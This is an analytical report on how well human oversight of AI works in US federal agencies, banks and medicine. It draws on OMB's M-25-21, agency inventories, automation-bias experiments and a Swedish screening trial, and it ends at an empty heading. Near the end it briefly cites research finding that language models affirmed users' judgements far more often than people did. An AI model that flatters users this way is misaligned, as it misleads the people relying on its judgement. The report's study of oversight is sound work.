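Under M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, arrange human oversight, offer appeals and take feedback from users and the public. The oversight provision requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable. "Suitable" is even vaguer than the AI Act's "commensurate", which comes with three factors to consider. In a footnote, OMB accepts that a safety mechanism may have to act before anyone could approve the action, but the agency must still work out what oversight is appropriate.

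Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place, and had to safely stop using any high-impact system that didn't meet them. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice with a written finding that it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. An agency can also determine that a use on the presumed high-impact list isn't high-impact.

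M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum from 2024. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, finds that M-25-21 keeps testing, impact assessment and human oversight but adds an exemption for pilots. It also drops the right to opt out and the duty to give public notice in plain language. The loss of notice weakens the appeals that remain, because people who don't know that an AI system contributed to a decision have less reason to ask for a human to review it.

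OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight", so agencies should classify uses by their inherent risk. But human involvement can still affect the classification under the "principal basis" test, because an agency can argue that an official makes the decision and the AI system only informs it. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed 110 uses in the category "presumed high-impact but determined not to be". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the data, told FedScoop that many agencies made this argument, and called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the earlier policy, thinks it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process.

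Friedler's question is easier to answer, but it would also cover a search engine that an official uses to find a form. Still, the present test works less well for the hiring tool. If a federal agency's oversight plan had two recruiters read every proposed rejection for six minutes, the agency could claim that the tool isn't the principal basis for rejecting anyone, and it would then no longer be required to have an oversight plan.

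### What agencies reported

Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses each year. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* counts 3,611 uses at 41 agencies in OMB's consolidated file for 2025, of which 445 are high-impact. The agencies gave these answers on three of the safeguards:

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator training | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
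| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

The last column looks worse than it is because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to answer these questions only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. The 128 uses for which agencies did answer are more informative. Of these, 29 per cent had a fail-safe and one in eight had an appeal process. The agencies reported these answers themselves, and nobody has audited them.

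The form is a poor measure of oversight because it does not record who oversees a system, how many cases they handle or how often they overrule it. AI Analytics labels one safeguard "human failsafe", but OMB's question doesn't mention a person, so software that shuts down automatically would count. An agency could truthfully report that every safeguard is in place even if its reviewers have eight seconds per file.

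As the April deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Labor had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or retired them. NASA said the proper guardrails were in place for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed that monitoring was still in progress and the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services were among those that had not published an update.

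Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. The change may well have been correct, since a general office assistant isn't an obvious threat to anyone's rights. But an agency that reclassifies a system just as the duties for high-impact uses take effect should explain why.

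When the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July, it often didn't explain changes to the status of its tools, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Its border agency downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards, although OMB generally requires agencies to publish a justification for each such determination. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", which can exempt it from the safeguards, although it had been operational since September 2025. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool first deployed in January 2026, probably not the one behind the training error a few months earlier. DHS raised a Transportation Security Administration screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but marked appeals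 as not applicable. Tom Bowman of CDT objected that an error by this tool could stop somebody from travelling or lead to their detention.

Waivers are rare. FedScoop found one, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. Some agencies planned from the start to use few. Langevin notes that the Department of Labor expected none, and the National Law Review reports that the National Archives allows them only in "exceptional circumstances". But the low number is weak evidence of compliance. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year, so it is easier for an agency to call a system a pilot or "not high-impact".

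M-25-21 was still in force in July 2026, when DHS published its overdue inventory. Agencies have to submit new compliance plans every two years until 2036, so OMB evidently meant the memorandum to last.

### Banks and the doubts about human-in-the-loop

Federal agencies have struggled to document their oversight, and some financial regulators question whether the most common form of oversight, having a person check individual outputs, works. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported on 21 May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation between countries, consider these checks inadequate. They think it matters more to keep somebody accountable for the whole process.

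In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI, with large international banks, UK-focused banks and insurers. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026), participants described AI agents as a challenge to human-in-the-loop oversight, and several wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. The Bank's AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology firms and universities, discussed the problem in February 2026. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), one member thought that errors might become difficult to detect as adoption grows, and that firms might need to monitor the individual components of a system in real time rather than its outputs. Others noted that agents leave less time to escalate a problem. The Bank has not adopted these views as policy.

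The argument about errors is more serious. A bank can slow an agent down or hire more reviewers, though both cost money. But if an agent's early mistake has affected every later figure in the file, more time won't help an officer much unless she goes back to the original documents.

The alternatives also have problems. Some consortium members suggested predefined circuit breakers for the riskiest uses, while others warned that a kill switch could block payments across the financial system. Accountability for the whole process is only useful if it is clear who is accountable for what. In the UK, named senior managers answer personally for parts of a firm's business, but Rundle (2026) argues in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* that AI exposes a gap in this accountability. In October, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, published examples of good and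 poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). Rundle thinks they do little to clarify what the regulator expects. Most roundtable participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, though firms have an interest in keeping their freedom.

There is still a good case for reviewing individual decisions. An executive accountable for a bank's mortgage lending has a reason to pay for testing and enough staff, and she can see patterns across thousands of cases. But a family that the system wrongly refuses today may lose the house before she notices the pattern, whereas a loan officer could reverse the refusal the same afternoon. Individual reviews also give the executive evidence she needs. Unless somebody works out the right answer for at least a sample of cases, her monitoring can show that refusals have risen but not whether they were wrong.

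The choice depends mostly on volume and how serious an error would be, two of the factors in the OCC's framework for US bank examiners. A bank that makes 30 large business loans a week can and should give each one an hour of an officer's time, but it can't do the same for two million card payments a day. The officials' doubts are justified for the payments but much less so for the loans. Many people in finance still want a human in the loop, including speakers at a Bloomberg event described in October by Bowie (2026) in *AI assistants for human overseers?*, though Bowie wonders how long this will last.

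### Where arrangements break down

Some reviewers lack authority by design. M-25-21 requires someone who did not help develop a system to review its impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk, but the memorandum does not oblige that official to act on them. A reviewer who finds that a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants can record the problem, but the agency can still deploy the tool. Chief AI officers have more formal power, since they oversee compliance and only they can grant waivers. However, Langevin notes that some hold the post temporarily or combine it with unrelated duties, with little support. Such an officer will find it hard to question a department that wants to deploy its system quickly.

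AI use is also growing faster than the staff to oversee it. Agencies disclosed nearly 70 per cent more AI uses in 2025 than in the year before, partly because NASA had started to count its research projects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists limited workforce capacity among the obstacles to adoption, and the Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) finds that agencies are adopting AI rapidly, often with fewer resources. Small agencies can have the least capacity even where the stakes are high. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, DC, cited funding and staffing pressures in its compliance plan, according to FedScoop. Langevin reports that the agency was still working out its procedures for high-impact AI and for waivers.

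Banks are also short of AI expertise, but there the shortage seems to hold back new systems, because a bank's risk department can usually block a launch until it is satisfied. Roundtable participants told the Bank of England that their risk departments' caution, partly due to a lack of skills, may delay AI projects. At DHS, by contrast, systems were already in use when the deadline passed, and they stayed in use despite the shortage of documented safeguards.

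Organisations also tend to think about oversight after they have bought the system. Langevin reports that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase they should assess risk. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before deployment, which can be months after an agency signs the contract. The employer in the hiring example may not discover until then that the tool always shows the score first or doesn't record how long a recruiter spends on a file. The vendor may charge for a change or refuse to make it. OMB recommends contract terms on monitoring and performance, but doesn't require them. Banks face a related problem after the purchase. Members of the AI Consortium pointed out that vendors can update their models at short notice. A recruiter who has learned where a tool goes wrong would have to relearn it after such an update.

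In a more optimistic account, *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one*, Wang (2026) reports from nearly a hundred conversations that organisations which confidently expand their use of AI have a disciplined practice of human judgement around every automated decision. Wang runs a company and was promoting a forthcoming book about the method. The article doesn't compare these organisations with others that had the same discipline and failed, or that did well without it, so its central claim remains untested. Some of its advice is still sound, such as asking where a system should not be used. An employer could ask a vendor this before signing a contract, and could also ask the vendor to hide the score until a recruiter has read the application, log the recruiter's first opinion, and give notice of every change to the model.

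## Whether required oversight prevents harm: the evidence

The frameworks all depend on the prediction that a person overseeing an AI system will notice and correct its errors without overturning too many sound decisions. A lender makes a specific version of this prediction when it counts on its loan officer to reverse 150 of 200 wrongful refusals.

### Green's review of 41 policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), the best-known challenge to this assumption, appeared when the EU AI Act was still a draft. Green collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 passed or proposed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten texts about controversial American tools for scoring defendants and families. He found three approaches to human oversight.

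| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | A token human step is enough to escape the restriction |
| Stress the official's discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Nobody defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

Some of Green's evidence concerns people who trusted a system too much. Police in London judged face recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Other people rejected a system's advice, such as American judges who often detained defendants it had recommended releasing. Whether those decisions were errors depends partly on how much risk a judge should accept. But Green also cites findings that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which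 is much harder to defend.

In contrast, one study in Green's review found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green mentions this only briefly, but it suggests that it is more useful to ask when oversight works than whether it does.

Green's second criticism is that requiring oversight makes people comfortable with systems they should reject. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's supreme court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence is useless, and that a court that doubts a score's accuracy shouldn't show it to judges.

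Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human oversight planned for it, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The evidence requirement is the better part of the proposal, because public approval of every system would be slow and a vote is a poor way to find out whether a reviewer catches errors. NIST's Playbook suggests evaluating oversight before deployment in high-stakes settings, and Green would make this a condition of use.

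Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, so his critique is narrower than its reputation suggests and doesn't cover a safety officer who tracks error rates each month. He also says it is an open empirical question how far better design could improve individual review.

### Why a better system can make its reviewer harmful

The standard benchmark on this question is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools more than 300 effect sizes from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The difference was −0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is small but fairly certain.

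That average combines cases with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone.

This pattern can follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and wrongly overturns 1 per cent of its correct decisions.

| In 10,000 decisions | Weaker system | Stronger system |
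|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 500 | 50 |
| Sound decisions she wrongly overturns | 90 | 99 |
| Errors left | 590 | 149 |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but she cuts the weaker system's errors by two fifths and increases the stronger system's by half. On these figures, she reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above about 2 per cent. If a deployer upgrades its system and keeps the same review procedure, the review may therefore make its decisions worse.

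This supports changing what reviewers do more than removing them. All errors count equally in the table, but preventing one fatal overdose justifies many unnecessary queries. An employer could also ask reviewers to override the system only when they have information the system lacks.

### Professionals with a discriminatory adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" adviser took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men strongly and Germans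 somewhat. The "fair" adviser was not given either.

In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants, for a job or a loan. Of the professionals, 460 worked alone, 474 with the fair adviser and 477 with the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed.

Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair adviser, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic adviser, they discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair adviser than the generic one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for any rule that relies on making overseers aware of a problem, as Article 14 of the AI Act does for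 automation bias.

However, the professionals often didn't follow the advice. Even when the adviser graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

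People who mostly ignore an adviser can still absorb its prejudice, because an adviser that always pushes the same way can change the outcome for a group while changing few decisions. Suppose recruiters would choose the woman in 520 of 1,000 pairs of one man and one woman. If the adviser changes their minds in 50 of those 520 cases, they choose the woman in only 470. No single recruiter would notice the shift, and neither would an inspector who checked only whether recruiters sometimes disagreed with the system.

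*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report on the study, recommends monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people make with AI, as well as testing the AI for bias. It also recommends guidelines on when to override the AI and data for overseers on their own performance. This advice is sound because the bias in the experiment came from both the AI and the professionals, and a test of the software alone would have missed the professionals' bias.

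The experiment has limits. The professionals earned about five euros, never met the applicants and had little information that the adviser lacked. A real recruiter can read the application, which gives her a better chance of spotting a bad recommendation, but she also answers to an employer. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen volunteers are a small sample, but an overseer who shares her employer's preferences is clearly a weak check on those preferences.

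### Wrong advice and missing alarms

Some of the clearest measurements of automation bias come from medicine, because researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI for diagnosis. In one study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In another, ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without real AI prompts.

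| Readers | The AI's fault | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Suggested the wrong rating | 79.7% rated correctly | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Suggested the wrong rating | 81.3% rated correctly | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Suggested the wrong rating | 82.3% rated correctly | 45.5% |
| British screening readers | Failed to mark a cancer | 71% of cancers found (median) | 39% |

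Experience helped, but even the best radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Real systems don't have an error rate of 12 in 40, and nobody's health depended on the ratings, so the size of the effect in a clinic could be quite different. The British result is more worrying for frameworks that rely on alerts, because a reader who sees no mark may be reassured and has no alert to override.

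Training is the usual remedy, and M-25-21, Canada's directive and the AI Act all require some. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy received suggestions from a language model. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three of six cases, and those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the harm, but it did not prevent it.

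AI can also fail to help when its advice is good. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. AI did help in a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, where doctors found growths in 54.8 per cent of patients when software marked possible growths on the screen, compared with 40.4 per cent without it.

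The most likely explanation is the effort that checking takes. A doctor can see in a second whether a marked spot is a growth, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez treats this as a hypothesis because the GPT-4 trial didn't test it, but other research supports it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance if checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone, and other work in which explanations increased it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduced over-reliance. Having recruiters read an application before they see its score is therefore one of the better-supported practices in this field.

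After four Polish endoscopy centres introduced detection software, 19 experienced doctors found growths in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they performed without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study compared two three-month periods and could not exclude other causes, such as a different mix of patients. If the effect is real, doctors who oversee such software lose some of the skill they need to oversee it, and a hospital that switches off a faulty system will rely on doctors who have become slightly worse at finding growths themselves.

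The other finding concerns a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors used it daily without recognising how poor it was, because each saw one patient at a time. Discovering this required collecting results for thousands of patients, which is a job for the hospital rather than the person at the bedside, so Green's case for institutional oversight is strongest here.

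### Matching the number of readers to the risk

A Swedish breast cancer screening trial is a rare case in which researchers varied human involvement according to risk and measured the outcomes for people. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, which began in April 2021, 105,934 women were randomly assigned either to that procedure or to one in which an AI score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes how the trial worked.

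| AI score | Share of mammograms (approximate) | Radiologists | Marks on suspicious areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 70% | One | None |
| 8–9 | 20% | One | Available after a first look without them |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Available after a first look without them |

In earlier studies, the highest-scoring tenth contained 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that screening found, so a second reader had far more to find there than elsewhere. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. They knew each woman's score from the start but looked at the image before seeing any marks, which partly follows the practice of deciding before seeing the AI's output.

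Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the results at screening in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years, including some that the radiologists missed.

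| | AI-supported reading | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group and produced seven more false alarms, with 44 per cent fewer readings. This is strong evidence against the idea that more human involvement is always safer. Under a rule requiring two people to read every mammogram, radiologists would have spent nearly twice as much time and found fewer cancers.

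ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12 per cent. But the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent reduction to an 18 per cent increase. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that the new procedure was at most 20 per cent worse. It did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers detected may never have harmed anyone.

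The trial's main limitation as evidence on human oversight is that no group had AI without a radiologist. It therefore can't show how many of the AI's errors the single reader caught, or whether the 70 per cent of women with low scores needed a reader at all. It also changed the number of readers and introduced the marks at the same time, so their effects can't be separated. The readers were mostly experts who read at least 5,000 cases a year. A clinic with junior staff can't assume it would get the same results, given how badly inexperienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions.

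### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish applied the idea to operators who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Here the person protects the machine and the organisations that built it and chose to use it.

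Green describes a case in Detroit where police arrested a Black man because of a wrong face recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers. So did the police chief, who called it sloppy investigative work and disciplined those responsible. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. At that error rate, investigators have to reject 24 matches for each one they accept, and sooner or later someone will accept a wrong one.

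The officers were still at fault, as Green accepts, because they could have investigated properly before making an arrest. But the chief and the companies had made that mistake much more likely, and blaming only the officers would leave the same system in place for the next case. Green concludes that only a ban on police face recognition would remedy such harms. This case can't prove that, because a rule against arresting anyone on a match alone might also have prevented the arrest.

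Doctors may soon be in a similar position. Sánchez explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. The body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. Sánchez endorses advice that doctors record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation. This protects a doctor who had time to think, but an overworked doctor would be recording evidence of her own fault.

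One way to identify a crumple zone is to compare who would take the blame with who sets the working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a condition called tracing, which requires that a system's behaviour be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who has eight seconds per file does not meet that condition.

### What effective oversight needs

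Researchers have responded to this evidence mainly by asking what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets out the four conditions of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. It treats the problem as one of design and identifies three kinds of factor, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises as technical, individual and environmental. An organisation can change the interface, choose and train its overseers differently, or improve their working conditions. According to Leiden University (2026), the legal scholar Melanie Fink draws a similar list from the text of Article 14, organising its requirements around the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment.

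The experiments suggest that some of these conditions are harder to meet than others. The 44 physicians could reject any suggestion, had training and presumably wanted to get the diagnosis right. They seem to have lacked epistemic access, since the errors were difficult to see without redoing the work. An organization can give an overseer authority by adding a line to a policy, but it may need a different system, or information from outside the current one, before she can tell good output from bad.

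In the 2023 paper on institutionalised distrust, Johann Laux expects overseers to fail. Democracies surround fallible officials with checks rather than relying on finding perfect ones, and Laux wants to design AI oversight the same way. A lender, for example, could have a second officer recheck a sample of files without seeing the first decision, and move people out of the role before they stop paying attention. This approach fits the evidence better than searching for vigilant individuals. However, checks cost money, and the second officer is susceptible to the same biases as the first.

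Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that regulators and researchers focus too much on one person and one machine. In Banks's account, professionals gain the expertise for oversight by dealing with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken those relationships. For example, a radiologist who gets a confident answer from a system has less reason to ask a colleague who might disagree. Banks cites research in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49 per cent more often than people did.

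The Swedish trial partly fits this view, because its radiologists could refer difficult images to a meeting where two of them decided together. But relationships can also make oversight worse, as when the recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed deferred to their employers. Banks's theory would be more useful if it predicted which relationships help. An organisation could test this fairly easily by having some reviewers discuss a weekly sample of cases and comparing their error rates with those of reviewers who work alone.

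### Which findings apply to newer systems

Most of these experiments used systems that organisations would now consider old. The tendency to follow wrong advice should carry over to newer systems, because it doesn't seem to depend on the source of the advice. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it came from an "AI system" or a "human expert". Overseers' own prejudices should also carry over, since a better model has no obvious effect on, for example, whether an Italian banker prefers Italian borrowers.

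The size of each effect is much less likely to last. The generic adviser in the European study presented its grades as plus and minus signs in a table, and a chatbot that argues for its choice might persuade more people or annoy them. The Swedish results come from one version of one product, with thresholds tuned to it, so a clinic that installs a new version needs to check that the top tenth still contains most of the cancers. GPT-4's score of 92 per cent is also out of date, but as models improve, AI will outperform its overseer on more tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made results worse on such tasks.

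*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that researchers designed the standard models of human involvement for classifiers that hand their output to a person. An AI agent may instead pass its output to another program and act on the result before anyone sees it. None of the experiments on radiologists, recruiters or physicians covers that situation, so they give little guidance on how often a person watching an agent would step in at the right moment.

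*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight well before the output becomes too advanced for people to understand, which has long worried researchers. For example, a programmer may understand every line of code that an agent writes but be unable to read 50,000 lines in a few days. The paper quotes Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who argue that current approaches to building and deploying agents contribute to the "degradation" of human oversight.

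AI models also make mistakes when they are used to check other AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by language models of whether work complied with a set of rules. The evidence of any error was always visible, and some of the work came with an elaborate record of the steps behind it. These records made some models confidently reject correct work. They did not make the models miss errors, although research on people suggests they might. Adding a single label removed part of the effect, so it may depend heavily on the prompt and the model.

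A company that replaced its human reviewers with such a model could find that fewer errors got through but more sound work was rejected. Someone would then have to check the rejections, and would need to know that most mistakes were now false alarms. A reviewer who had learned from automation bias research to distrust approvals would focus on the approvals instead, and could miss the work that had been wrongly rejected.

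## Whether flexible requirements can be enforced

Overseers are more likely to catch errors if they have enough time, the right information and an employer who doesn't mind disagreement. All of this costs money, and a flexible requirement lets the organisation decide how much to spend. Critics therefore doubt that a word like "commensurate" makes organisations do more than they would anyway.

### The argument against flexible terms

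Critics argue that flexible terms let organisations define adequate oversight for themselves, that those organisations gain if oversight is cheap, and that outsiders can't see how well it works. If all three claims are true, a flexible requirement changes little apart from the paperwork. Langer and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on compliance testing, warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant. They worry most about audits that rely on explanations written afterwards, because in hindsight an organisation can present almost anything as the best possible option.

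The premise that organisations define the requirements for themselves is true of NIST's framework, under which each organisation sets its own risk tolerance. Under the EU AI Act, the organisation makes the first judgement, but an authority can overrule it. The authority could also compare organisations that use the same system, such as a credit union that reviews every refusal and an online lender that reviews one in ten, and its decisions would gradually establish what counts as "commensurate" oversight. But Article 14 doesn't apply to credit scoring until December 2027, so for now the premise is nearly true of the Act as well.

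Organisations may not gain from cheap oversight. By reviewing fewer refusals, the online lender saves 900 hours of work a year, or $36,000 at $40 an hour. It also turns away about 135 more creditworthy applicants than the credit union. If each would have brought in $400 of profit, the lender loses $54,000 to save $36,000, and it should hire more officers whatever the law requires. The lender comes out ahead only if the profit per loan is less than about $270.

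An employer with 12,000 applicants is in a different position, because it loses almost nothing by wrongly rejecting one if somebody equally good gets the job. A public office even saves money when it wrongly refuses a benefit. The premise therefore holds best when the people affected are not customers the organisation wants to keep, which is also when those people most need an enforceable rule.

A refused applicant sees only the refusal, but a bank examiner can read the files and an auditor can compare the review procedure with the records. They usually find evidence that a review took place, but not that it worked. Few of the texts require anyone to measure whether reviews work, though a regulator could require this and still keep the terms flexible.

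### The case for flexible terms

AI systems differ too much for one rule about human involvement to suit them all. Ten minutes of human review per decision would be more than enough for a parking permit application but negligent for a mortgage. The OCC similarly tells its examiners that each bank is different and that they should apply judgement based on its size, complexity and risk profile.

Fixed rules also go out of date. The OCC calls its framework a "living document" and intends to update it regularly as the technology and its uses change. Laws take longer to change. The EU institutions took almost six months, from November 2025 to May 2026, to agree on the Digital Omnibus, even though its most urgent purpose was to postpone some dates. The drawback of guidance is that an agency can weaken it as quickly as improve it.

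People can comply with an easily checked rule without doing the work it is meant to ensure. If a regulator required six minutes per file, a reviewer could leave each one open for six minutes while answering email.

These are good reasons to let organisations choose their methods, but weaker reasons to let them avoid finding out whether those methods work. A regulator could allow a lender to use full review, targeted review or a second system, and still require it to measure and report how many wrongful refusals remain. Someone would then have to make a political decision about how many are acceptable, whether the rules about reviewers are flexible or fixed.

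### Fines, examiners and promises

The enforceability of a text depends on what stands behind it as well as on its wording.

| Text | Legal force | Who checks | Consequence of poor oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | None by itself | Nobody, unless a contract or statute refers to it | None by itself |
| OCC framework | None by itself; other banking law still applies | Bank examiners | None under the framework; possible action for unsafe or unlawful practices |
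| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding, with the first high-risk duties due in December 2027 | National authorities | Orders to correct or withdraw; fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| White House Accord | None; a public promise | Auditors and board committees that the companies appoint | Embarrassment, and perhaps later regulation |

According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use its framework to assess themselves and doesn't intend it to set enforceable standards. An examiner who finds that nobody reads a payment agent's alerts can ask the bank why, but can't cite the framework as a rule that the bank broke. The OCC also notes in the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, that AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations.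 For example, a US lender must still give refused applicants its specific reasons, which will be hard for an officer who can't explain the system's output.

The EU has the opposite combination. Its standard is binding, but its authorities start further from the daily work. Article 99 of the AI Act sets three bands of fines. The highest, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, is for prohibited uses, and the lowest is for giving authorities false information. Failures of oversight by providers and deployers fall in the middle band. For large companies, the limit is the fixed sum or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to 3 per cent, or €300 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is whichever is lower, so a software company with a turnover of €4 million could be fined up to €120,000. Each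 member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so an office that wrongly refuses benefits may face no fine.

National authorities can also demand documents and order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. Losing access to the EU market would worry many providers more than the fine. If the documents don't show whether a system has infringed fundamental rights, an equality body can ask for technical tests. These tests would measure how often the software makes mistakes but not how often a loan officer notices them, which matters just as much under Article 14.

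### The White House Accord

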